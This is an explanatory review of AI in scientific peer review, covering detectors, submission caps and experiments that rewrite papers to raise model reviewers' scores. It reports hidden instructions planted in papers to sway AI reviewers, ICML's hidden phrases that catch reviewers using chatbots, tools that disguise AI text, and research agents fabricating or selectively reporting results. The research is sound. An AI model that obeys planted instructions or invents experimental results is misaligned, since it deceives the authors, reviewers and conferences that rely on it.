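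*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) also links AI-assisted reviewing with leniency. When AI helps write both the papers and the reviews, that leniency could be mistaken for self-preference. If reviewers who use AI are lenient towards weak papers, and a larger share of AI-written papers are weak, then AI-written papers will benefit more on average, even if reviewers treat equally weak papers the same regardless of who or what wrote them.

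AI reviews may also change which flaws get attention. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words associated with different topics in 10,389 reviews at *Organization Science*. Heavily AI-generated reviews emphasized theory more and data less than reviews by people did. If authors learn to expect such reviews, they will have more reason to work on how a paper frames its contribution than on its evidence.

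### Whether good writing still indicates good research

Reviewers and editors have limited time, so they may take clear writing as a hint of careful research. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that moderators at arXiv, the main preprint site for AI research, used to skim abstracts but now find polished papers that turn out to be meaningless on close reading. One person it interviewed suggested that the old signal "could be inverted", so that fluent prose would be a reason for suspicion.

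The *Organization Science* results are partly consistent with that. Gartenberg and colleagues grouped papers submitted after ChatGPT's release by the detector's score for their abstracts.

| AI score of the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 percent | 44 percent | 12 percent |
| 15 to 30 percent | 39 percent | 13 percent |
| 30 to 70 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
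| Above 70 percent | 70 percent | 3 percent |

Heavy AI use didn't make the papers easier to read. Their abstracts had longer words and more jargon, but also fewer hedges and more specific details. Writing style can't explain all the rejections, because papers with more AI text did worse even when they were equally readable.

Chatbots may not have made these papers worse, however. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors whose papers tend to be rejected may use chatbots more. In either case, editors still rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers before sending them to reviewers, so the signals of quality had not completely collapsed. The detector also can't identify AI help with ideas, code or analysis, so many papers with little AI writing may have relied on AI in other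 ways.

*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) studies one feature of elaborate writing at ICLR, the share of an abstract made up of long words that aren't technical terms. It compares 124,615 human reviews of papers from 2018 to 2025 with 81,850 reviews that a single family of models produced from the same prompt in early 2025. The models judged old and new papers in the same way, so if human reviewers' preferences changed over the years and the models' didn't, the change probably came from the reviewers and not from the papers.

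In 2018 to 2020, after Zheng controlled for other features of the text, an abstract with more complex wording than 90 percent of the others had a human score 0.075 standard deviations higher than one with average wording. By 2023 to 2025, the difference had fallen to 0.002. For the model reviewers, it fell from 0.109 to 0.094. Forty random lists of words didn't show the same divergence between people and models.

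Zheng argues that reviewers stopped rewarding complex vocabulary once chatbots made it easy to produce. That fits signalling theory, but the timing is a problem. Human reviewers' preference for it had almost disappeared by ICLR 2023, and Zheng places those reviews after ChatGPT's release. The data that Arbuzov and colleagues used show that reviewers had posted them by early November 2022, several weeks before the release. The preference was also close to zero in 2020. Chatbots may have kept it from returning, but they can't have caused the first drop. Zheng also didn't try to detect which abstracts were AI-written, so the study can't show whether reviewers treated those differently.

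The models still gave higher scores to papers with complex vocabulary in 2025, when any author could add it in seconds. A conference that used such a model to score papers would reward something that human reviewers had learned to ignore, and authors could rewrite their papers to exploit this.

Human reviewers still give some weight to presentation. ICLR reviewers give separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation, and *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) compares reviewers who read the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, a reviewer who gave one more point for presentation tended to give an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the other marks held constant. This difference was around two fifths as large as the one for an extra point for contribution. Part of it may arise because reviewers who like a paper mark its writing more generously.

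None of these results shows whether reviewers have become worse at finding good research. Knight's study comes closer by comparing decisions on a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions with later citations. Knight estimates that the link between acceptance and citations has weakened, as Wang and colleagues report. Knight suggests this is because reviewers have less attention for each paper and because good presentation no longer helps them decide which papers deserve more of it. The weaker link alone doesn't show how much each reason contributes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, partly because acceptance itself brings a paper more readers.

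Arbuzov and colleagues looked for a similar change in the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. How far two reviewers agree depends both on how much they differ over the same paper and on how much papers differ from one another. If *B* is the variance between papers and *W* is the variance among reviews of the same paper, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is

*B* / (*B* + *W*)

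At ICLR 2023, the variance in ratings between papers (*B*) was 0.73 and the variance among reviewers of the same paper (*W*) was 2.27, which gives a correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper. Two years later, *B* had fallen to 0.49 and *W* to 2.05, so the correlation was 0.19. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less, but the papers had become harder to tell apart by their ratings. The share of ratings that marked a clear accept fell from 12 to 8 percent.

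Signal collapse could look like this if chatbots made weak papers resemble strong ones. But the share of low ratings stayed at about a third. If polish were raising the scores of weak papers, that share should have fallen, unless the papers were also getting weaker. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether submissions have become more mediocre or reviewers have become reluctant to give high scores, and they have no measure of AI use.

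The volume of papers may do more harm than their polish. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's selection using each year's scores. Of the papers that many independent reviewers would have ranked in the top tenth, the simulated conference rejected 13 percent in 2023, 17 percent in 2026 and 25 percent in 2027. Most of the overall loss of accuracy in 2027 occurred because each paper had about three reviews instead of four and reviewers had four possible ratings instead of six. Restoring the old number of reviews would take about 50 more working years of researchers' time and recover less than half of the accuracy the simulation lost that year.

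## Experiments that revise papers to please a model reviewer

Evaluator exploitation is hard to demonstrate in peer review because a revised paper may deserve its higher score. Better evidence should raise the score, and a clearer explanation of the same evidence may deserve to. Suppose a paper tests a method on two datasets. A model reviewer might raise its score if the authors added a third dataset, explained how the first two differ, or just called their tests comprehensive. The first change improves the science, the second helps readers judge it, and the third only makes it sound better.

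Holding the science fixed while a model rewrites the text rules out improvements to the science, but it doesn't separate clearer writing from overselling. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another, depending on whether the underlying work supports it. Holding the evidence fixed can also make real progress look like gaming, because an author can improve a paper by working out what existing results imply, without running a new experiment.

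Asking a model for criticism before submitting isn't exploitation. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* describes a system that generates hundreds of possible concerns about a draft. In a test on ten ICLR papers, 512 concerns per paper covered 79 percent of the issues that the actual reviewers raised. An author who gets such a list early enough can still run a missing experiment. Few authors would read 512 concerns, though. When models picked 32 from a pool of 256, the better of two selection methods covered only 39 percent of the issues.

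An author who cares only about acceptance could skip the experiments and have a model rewrite the draft until its score goes up.

### Ten rounds of review and revision

Hatzel and colleagues tested this on the 984 language-research papers whose human and model scores they had compared. ACL 2025, a large conference in the field, had accepted two thirds of these papers, and the rest were rejected submissions. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba first reviewed every paper under five prompts, ranging from a bare request for a review to detailed guidelines for a strict senior reviewer. The researchers chose Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B for the revision experiment, partly because its performance held up relatively well across prompts.

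In each round, Qwen reviewed the paper, used the review to write an edit, and checked that the edit was of a permitted type. The next round started from the edited paper. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the last score with the first. The loop did not discard edits for lowering the score.

They ran the loop with three sets of instructions. The cosmetic version forbade changes of substance. The default version neither forbade nor encouraged them. The adversarial version told the model to get the paper accepted by any means, including inventing results. As a control, Qwen also reviewed the original papers ten times with no edits.

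| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27 percent | 45 percent | 28 percent |
| Default | 31 percent | 44 percent | 25 percent |
| Adversarial | 36 percent | 36 percent | 28 percent |
| Cosmetic | 36 percent | 42 percent | 22 percent |

The paper's main result is that scores rose for 36 percent of papers after cosmetic edits, but scores also rose for 27 percent of papers without any edits. The difference between the shares of scores that rose and fell is a fairer measure. It was 14 percentage points with cosmetic edits and about −1 without edits, so the edits did raise scores, but the effect was small (0.20 on a standardised scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). The effect was larger among rejected papers, where 42 percent of scores rose and 19 percent fell.

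Over the whole sample, neither of the other two settings had a statistically significant effect under the researchers' strict test. Oddly, allowing the model to invent results helped less than forbidding it to change anything important. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that invented material may have introduced contradictions that the next review penalised, or that safety training made the model reluctant to fabricate. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because in the adversarial setting the model almost always chose to add descriptions of new experiments, a type of edit that the researchers define as including experiments nobody ran. The published percentages for this setting fit a sample of 660 papers rather than 984, so its results may not be exactly comparable with the others.

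Much of the rise and fall in scores came from the reviewer's inconsistency. Qwen reviewed each unedited paper three times with the prompt used in the loop, and 79 percent of the papers received at least two different scores.

### How closely the models agree with people

Raising a model's scores is easier to dismiss as gaming if those scores measure quality poorly, but human scores are a weak standard too. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, the correlation between two reviewers was only 0.264. Qwen's correlation with human reviewers was 0.281 averaged over the five prompts and 0.385 with its best prompt, so it seems to be at least as good a guide to one reviewer's opinion as another reviewer would be.

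The comparison overstates how well the models agree with human reviewers, because it matches each model score with whichever human score was closest to it. If two human reviewers and a model each scored papers by flipping a coin, giving 4 for heads and 2 for tails, the model would agree with at least one of the two people three quarters of the time. Its correlation with the closest human score would be 0.5, while its correlation with one human reviewer chosen in advance would be zero.

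The distortion is smaller in the real data, partly because most of the rejected papers had only one human review to match. But it always favours the model. A human reviewer gets no such advantage on a paper with two reviews, because there is only one other reviewer to agree with. Choosing the best of five prompts after seeing the results also overstates the models' performance.

Other estimates of the agreement between AI and human scores vary widely. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores for ICLR papers, but 0.49 between different AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues report about 0.6 between AI and human scores on 64 older ICLR papers. Their figure uses the average of several human reviews, which varies less by chance than a single review. The models may also have seen those papers,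 and perhaps their reviews, during training. Yang and colleagues used unpublished preprints for their main experiment to avoid this problem.

GPT-5.4's reviews overlapped with the human reviews more than the scores might suggest. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, it mentioned roughly half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. However, another model judged what counted as a match, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.

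### New framing for the same evidence

Yang and colleagues got much larger gains than Hatzel and colleagues. Their benchmark contained more than 500 preprints, and they locked every table, figure, equation, proof and number. A model could freely rewrite sections such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and could rephrase the descriptions of methods and results as long as the facts stayed the same. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds and kept a new version only if the reviews became more favourable.

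Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) reviewed the papers on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. Revision raised scores by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least one point. Depending on the reviewer, the average score was between 3.8 and 5.1 before revision and between 5.3 and 6.0 after. A 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so the revisions typically moved a paper from rejection to the borderline.

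Chance can't explain most of the gain. Keeping the best of several versions would raise scores a little even if the edits did nothing, because some versions would score higher by chance. But when the same model reviewed the same version three times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points.

Changing how a paper presented its contribution worked better than smoothing its sentences or tidying its tables. In one case, the reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticised it for using only two datasets. After the rewrite, it scored 6. The new review listed the same two datasets as a strength, calling them "complementary data regimes", a phrase copied from the revised text. It still mentioned the narrow range of experiments as a weakness, but in milder terms.

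The rewriting model was better at drawing attention to strengths than at explaining away weaknesses. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86 percent of rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 32 percent. Criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds that raised the score. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to stop gaining from rewriting at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5.

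Yang and colleagues say that the scientific content stayed the same throughout, but their own check only partly supports this. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and only 20 pairs met the researchers' threshold for having the same content. On a scale where 2 means the same and 1 means partly different, the experimental setups averaged 1.93 and the main claims averaged 0.97.

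Some of the higher scores therefore went to papers that drew different conclusions from the same evidence, which is more than a change of presentation. If the new conclusions went beyond the evidence, the revision is still evaluator exploitation, and probably more harmful than flattering prose because it produces a misleading paper.

### Why the gains differ in size

In a simpler experiment, Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for one complete rewrite that would score higher. They did this for 60 ICLR papers, at about 25 cents each. Across 24 combinations of prompt, editor and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

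This experiment didn't hold the science fixed as strictly. The prompts told the editor to address every weakness and add missing content, although the editor couldn't run experiments. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support.

Yang and colleagues also tested several methods on a smaller set of papers, using the same reviewers and scale, which makes it easier to see what the repeated search adds.

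| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One full rewrite, as in Baumann and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewrites of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of common edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full search for a version the reviewer prefers | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The third method most resembles what a well-meaning author might do. The model revised the whole paper in response to reviews, but it wasn't told to exploit the reviewer and didn't choose edits based on what had worked before. This method still achieved more than half the gain of the full search. An author could therefore benefit from a model reviewer's preferences just by following its advice several times.

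Several differences could explain why Hatzel and colleagues found so little compared with Yang and colleagues. Their loop kept edits that lowered the score, and its reviewer scored inconsistently. Yang and colleagues kept only improvements and averaged three reviews per version. The definitions of success matter less than they seem to because, although Hatzel and colleagues counted any rise, the smallest normal step on their scale from 1 to 5 is half a point, which covers about as much of the scale as one point out of 10.

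The results also depend on which papers are revised. Yang and colleagues left out papers that models had already scored highly, while two thirds of Hatzel and colleagues' papers were good enough for a major conference. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that low initial scores were the easiest to inflate. Attempts on borderline papers succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, with an average gain of about 0.75 points.

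In the same study, rewriting succeeded more often for papers written by people than for papers written by AI, perhaps because AI-written papers were already in a style that the model reviewer scored highly. If so, rewriting should help less as more authors draft with a model, and people who write without one would be at a disadvantage, much like applicants who write their own résumé summaries.

### Breaking the argument and keeping the style

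A reviewer that rewards good framing could still be useful if it also detected bad reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this with 133 papers accepted at major AI conferences. They used a model to make small edits that broke the link between evidence and conclusions without changing the style. For example, it turned a correlation into a cause, or weakened a strong result until it no longer supported the conclusion.

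This produced 391 faulty variants. Another 540 variants had only surface changes, such as British instead of American spelling, a few typos or a different layout. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the faulty variants and judged that about 90 percent of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed about individual cases.

Twelve AI review systems reviewed the originals and the variants, and Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in each system's overall score, share of positive comments and number of comments about the paper's reasoning. A competent reviewer should react more strongly to a broken argument than to British spelling. None of the twelve did so to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures.

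This null result could have meant that the test was too weak to detect anything, so the researchers simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the paper's score. The simulated reviewer scored 1.70 on a combined measure of how much more a reviewer reacts to faulty logic than to surface changes, while the best real system scored 0.13.

The researchers also compared reviews of an original paper with reviews of a version that had only surface changes. The two shared between 27 and 57 percent of their points, depending on the system, so an author could get noticeably different criticism after changing little more than the spelling.

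These results seem to conflict with those from the AAAI-26 conference, whose review system caught 64 percent of the errors a model had planted in papers. But an error counted as caught if the review mentioned it, and a review can mention one more problem in a long list without becoming more negative overall. A decision would depend on that overall judgment. The AAAI system was also more elaborate than most of Dycke and Gurevych's, which worked from a single prompt and used older models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

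Human reviewers might miss many of the same flaws. Some of the edits overstate a claim in a single sentence, and Dycke and Gurevych didn't ask people to review the faulty papers. Their results show that these systems missed an important kind of error, but they don't show whether people would have done better.

A reviewer that responds to framing but not to reasoning would be easy to exploit. The experiments suggest that such reviewers exist, but the two weaknesses were tested in different models. A conference considering a particular model would have to run both tests on it.

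### From a higher score to an accepted paper

In most of these experiments, a favorable review was unusually easy to get because the editor had so much information about the reviewer. Hatzel and colleagues used Qwen for every role in the loop and didn't test whether other models or people would also favor the edited papers. Yang and colleagues' main experiment also used the same model as editor and reviewer. A real author usually won't know which model a reviewer uses, if any.

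Yang and colleagues therefore gave some of the revised papers to the other two models. The average gain was 1.42 points with the model that had guided the revision and 0.88 with a different one. Gains carried over mainly between the two Claude models, and averaged only about 0.57 between a Claude model and GPT-5-mini. The sample was probably small, since every average in this test is a multiple of one fifteenth.

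Matching the editor to the reviewer didn't always produce the largest gain. Papers revised for Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.20 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.93 with Sonnet 4, which suggests that Sonnet 4 raises its scores more readily. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did after a GPT model rewrote the paper, and they see this as consistent with self-preference. But they didn't test a Claude editor, so GPT reviewers may simply raise their scores more readily, whichever model rewrites the paper.

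Even partial transfer makes model reviewers vulnerable in a way that a group of people isn't. A quirk that pleases one human reviewer may annoy another, so their prejudices partly cancel out when a conference averages their scores. Baumann and colleagues argue that models share more of their errors, so one rewriting strategy can raise the scores that many of them give at once.

A higher model score also doesn't lead directly to acceptance, since official AI reviews like those at AAAI-26 carry no score. It is more likely to affect the decision through a reviewer who privately asks a model for a review and submits its rating. If one of a paper's four reviewers did this, a gain of 1.21 points would raise the average score by 0.30. Chance in the choice of reviewers has a larger effect. At ICLR 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed so much that the average of four scores had a standard deviation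 of about 0.7 for this reason alone. Rewriting would therefore rarely change the decision on a given paper, but across thousands of submissions it could still move a fair number over the acceptance threshold.

Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a change in a model's score doesn't show that a conference's decisions would change. Nobody in these experiments submitted both versions of a paper to a real conference. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both the original and the edited papers, which would also show whether model reviewers are easier to sway than human ones.

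Human reviewers may also be fairly easy to sway, since ICLR reviewers' overall ratings tend to rise with their presentation scores. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the AI scores. This could be a reason to trust human scores more, but the chairs who made those decisions had the same reviews in front of them, so the result shows which scores they followed more closely, not which better reflected quality.

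Weak papers seem to gain the most from these methods, so if every author used them, weak papers' scores would move closer to those of strong papers and the two would be harder to tell apart. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of decline in a score that authors aim at. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model reviewer should judge the methods, experiments and results first, separately from the quality of the writing, but they haven't tested whether this would make the reviewer harder to game.

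## Rules, limits and detection at conferences and arXiv

Conferences and preprint sites have responded to AI-written papers and reviews with bans, detectors and submission limits. This is an arms race only if people adapt to these measures and the institutions then respond to those adaptations.

Wang and colleagues sort the evidence from scientific publishing into six steps. Authors use AI to produce more papers, reviewers and conferences use AI to assess them, and authors learn to influence the AI reviewers. Institutions then introduce rules and detectors, and people look for ways around them. Finally, the resulting papers and reviews feed into the AI systems that write and judge later work. An arms race requires the fifth step, evasion, which Wang and colleagues count only when it responds to a control. A reviewer who starts rewording a chatbot's text after hearing about a detector is therefore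 evading it, while one who ignores a ban and keeps pasting in the text is not.

Four contests have got to different points:

| Contest | Move | Counter-move | Adaptation | Further counter-move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden requests to AI reviewers | Observed | Observed | Only in experiments | Only in experiments |
| Reviewers who delegate to a model | Observed | Observed | Not measured | Not observed |
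| AI-written papers | Observed | Observed | Only in experiments | Not observed |
| Mass submission to arXiv | Observed | Observed | Predicted | Not observed |

The practice of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers became public in July 2025, when an audit found 18 arXiv preprints with concealed requests for favourable treatment. Some conferences now explicitly prohibit such instructions. AISTATS 2026, a machine learning conference, treats them as misconduct, according to Wang and colleagues.

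Researchers have simulated the later steps in experiments. Wang and colleagues describe one in which a detection prompt caught many hidden instructions and moved the scores back towards normal, but worked less well once the attacker could adapt to it. A later system, SafeReview, trains an AI reviewer against attacks that grow stronger during training. Because the researchers acted as both attacker and defender, the results can't show what real authors did after the bans.

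### Marked manuscripts at ICML

To catch reviewers who broke its rules on using language models, ICML 2026 hid text in each paper's PDF that instructed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer would often submit both phrases without noticing. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They checked every match by hand and put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

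The conference organizers caught 506 reviewers who had used a model in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because of violations by 398 of the reviewers.

ICML could punish reviewers by rejecting their papers because it ties submitting to reviewing. It requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers has to review or help organise the conference. These duties also increase the number of reviewers as submissions grow. Rejecting a paper penalised its co-authors too, even if they had followed every rule. The other 108 people ICML caught weren't the nominated reviewer for any active paper, so they had none rejected for this reason.

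The check missed most of the AI use. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, but in a later survey that left out the people ICML had caught, 22.5 percent of respondents who had been under the ban admitted using a model. Models that ignored the hidden instruction explain little of the gap, because most models followed it over 80 percent of the time in earlier tests. The check could not detect reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper, or who rewrote the model's text and dropped the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless users.

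The method was public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers also had time to adapt, though we can't tell from the results whether they did. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that the same check flagged 2.9 percent of reviews under the looser policy, where a match carried no penalty, almost twice the rate under the ban. Reviewers under the ban may have used models less or hidden their use better. They may also have already been less keen on AI, since reviewers had a say in which policy they got.

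The randomised part of the trial rules out that last explanation, because a detector classed more reviews as human-written when reviewers were randomly assigned to the ban. But this result doesn't show whether those reviewers wrote the text themselves or disguised AI-written text.

### Two counts of the same papers

The hidden phrases test for one specific act. AI-text detectors use the finished text to estimate how it was written, and their results can depend heavily on the settings.

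The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers checked 969 submissions with Pangram, the detector that had screened ICLR's reviews (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags any window it rates as more than 75 percent likely to contain AI text. At these settings, Pangram flagged every window in 28.2 percent of the submissions.

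A long window might be flagged because of one short AI-written passage, so the organisers repeated the test with windows of about 100 words. This time, 12.7 percent of papers scored at least 90 percent. The organisers had also changed the cutoff, and the gap between the two tests' results is much larger when the cutoff is the same.

| Window size | Papers scoring 90 percent or more | Papers scoring 100 percent |
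|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 42.7 percent | 28.2 percent |
| About 100 words | 12.7 percent | 2.2 percent |

The lower counts don't prove the higher ones wrong. Suppose a model wrote all of a 6,000-word paper, and the detector has an independent 98 percent chance of recognising each window as AI-written, whatever its size. The chance that it flags every window is 67 percent with 20 long windows, but only 30 percent with 60 short ones. Short windows also give the detector less text to judge. When the organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100 percent with long windows, but with short ones none did, and three scored below 90 percent.

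Pangram did well on text that people had written without AI. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, published before ChatGPT was released. Telling whether an author used AI for more than copy-editing is harder. The organisers tested several kinds of AI use on ten short passages, and Pangram flagged none of the passages where the use was permitted. But with only ten passages, a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten for some permitted use would still get all ten right about a third of the time.

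The organisers therefore combined the scores with other evidence. They rejected 178 papers. Of these, 77 scored at least 90 percent with the shorter windows, and 79 scored at least 80 percent and had an author with a suspicious pattern of submissions or another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50 percent, and their authors had denied or not declared using AI. Another 123 papers, with scores between 80 and 90 percent, could stay only if the authors produced a version history showing that AI hadn't added new substance. An author who had followed the rules but kept no drafts would have struggled to prove having followed them.

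There was little sign at NeurIPS that AI text was changing to escape detection. In 2025, 8.2 percent of the track's papers scored 100 percent at the original settings, and the share more than tripled in the year the organisers restricted AI writing. Authors trying to fool a well-known detector are unlikely to have submitted so many papers that it flagged from beginning to end. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) describes the view that detection wastes everyone's time because AI text will keep changing to escape it. The 2027 submissions will be a better test of that view, because authors now know that a high score can get a paper rejected.

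Rules without such enforcement may do even less. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found similar growth in AI-assisted writing at journals with and without AI policies. But the study didn't include the dates when journals adopted their policies, so the policies could still have slowed growth at journals where it would otherwise have been faster.

### Who gets wrongly accused

Many conferences let reviewers use a model to polish their reviews but not to write them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from generated ones. They took human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. They then ran five detectors on the results.

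The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, recognised more than 95 percent of the fully generated reviews. They also labelled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of the polished reviews as fully AI-written. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. The total would be that high only if every reviewer polished with AI, and would fall to 750 if a third of them did.

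Pangram flagged none of the unpolished human reviews, so all the false accusations based on it would fall on people who had used AI as the rules allow. Their risk would also depend on which model they chose, since Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5 percent of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. People who write in a second language have the most reason to ask for polishing, so they could face more of the false accusations.

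Evasion would increase the share of accused reviewers who are innocent. Saha and colleagues ran some generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to sound human, and the share that Pangram labelled as AI fell from 100 to 45 percent. Suppose a conference receives 900 polished reviews and 100 generated ones, and Pangram wrongly flags 3 percent of the polished ones. If nobody uses the tool, the conference accuses 127 people, 27 of them innocent. If all 100 generated reviews go through the tool, the conference accuses 72 people, and the 27 innocent people make up more than a third of them.

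Innocent reviewers who use the same tool to protect themselves can make their reviews more likely to be flagged. GPTZero flagged 3 percent of polished reviews before the tool rewrote them and 66 percent afterward.

A complete ban is easier to enforce against people who generate whole reviews, because a conference could then also act on reviews that Pangram labels as a mixture of human and AI text. That would catch 93 percent of the disguised reviews. But about three quarters of the polished reviews, which the ban also covers, would pass as human.

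Saha and colleagues caution against applying their error rates to the NeurIPS papers. A typical review in their data fits into one window, while a paper has many. NeurIPS rejected only papers with at least half of their windows flagged. If errors were independent across windows, a paper that AI had only polished would almost never reach that threshold. But if the errors come from an author's style, the detector could make the same mistake throughout a paper.

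### The cap at arXiv

With a submission limit, moderators don't have to work out who wrote what. arXiv has limited authors to three active submissions at a time since 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. The Decoder reports that arXiv also tightened its moderation of review articles and position papers in computer science, using earlier peer review as a filter.

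On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a cap of two submissions per person per month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with anyone who far exceeded it. By September 2026, monthly submissions had reached 40,363, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

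*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October. The cap didn't stop growth in its first month, but it may have reduced it. October's total was 4 percent above September's, compared with average growth of almost 3 percent a month over the previous two years. If submissions usually jump in October, 4 percent could be a slowdown. Comparing it with the change from September to October in earlier years would help test this, though AI tools have also improved since then.

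The cap also affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. Suppose 1,000 people had each planned to submit four in October. The cap would block 2,000 papers, or about 5 percent of the total, and a month of normal growth would offset more than half of that reduction.

Some of those papers could reach arXiv anyway. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. arXiv could test this by checking whether people who used to submit many papers now stop at two while their co-authors submit more. Someone who mass-produces papers alone with a chatbot has no co-authors to submit the rest, so the cap might limit such people even if total submissions keep rising.

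Authors probably sent more papers because AI made them easier to write, and would have done so without the 2024 limit. The 2026 limit is then another response to the increase in submissions, rather than a new round of an arms race. It would be a new round if arXiv had introduced it because people had found a way around the 2024 limit.

### A study that could find an arms race

Researchers have rarely measured how people adapt to a real policy. Wang and colleagues therefore call for studies that follow a particular defence over time and record how people respond, how they try to evade it, who bears the errors and extra work, and how the conference then adjusts.

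One way to do this would be to build on ICML's hidden phrases. A conference could put two different marks in every paper, tell a randomly chosen half of its reviewers about the first, and keep the second secret until after the decisions. The second mark would have to survive rewording. A request to cite a particular obscure paper might work, since Wang and colleagues report that random citations of this kind often survived a round of paraphrasing.

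Suppose each mark appears in 3 percent of reviews by people who know about neither. If each appears in only 1 percent of reviews by people who know about the first, the announcement has probably reduced AI use. If the first falls to 1 percent and the second stays at 3 percent, reviewers are still using models but have learned to remove the mark they know about. With 20,000 reviews in each half, a drop from 3 percent to 1 percent would be from about 600 matches to 200, far more than chance would produce. Reviewers talk to each other, so news of the first mark would spread and make the difference look smaller than it is.

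To measure the harm to innocent reviewers, the organisers would also have to include reviews they knew were written by humans and count how many the conference flagged. They would then need to follow the same reviewers for at least another year. If many learned to remove the first mark and the conference replaced it for that reason, the organisers would have recorded all four steps of an arms race.

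## Research systems with AI authors and AI reviewers

The rewriting experiments started from existing papers, most of them about research that people had done. A *research agent* is a language model that does the research as well as the writing. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, and drafts a paper about the results. Another model may then review the paper, and the agent may revise it in response.

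Reviewers usually assume that authors ran the experiments they describe. This assumption is less safe with an agent, because a model can write a convincing results section without running anything. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. Two case studies from 2026 found selective reporting rather than outright invention.

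### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and Together AI held Agents4Science, the first conference where AI was both the main author and the main reviewer. Agents4Science required an agent to contribute as much as a sole first author normally would. People could suggest ideas, check output and give feedback, but the agent had to do the coding, make the figures and write the paper. The conference didn't allow revisions after the reviews.

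*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' analysis of their conference. The conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three models rated each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the models' reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

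| Reviewer | Average rating | Average distance from the human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

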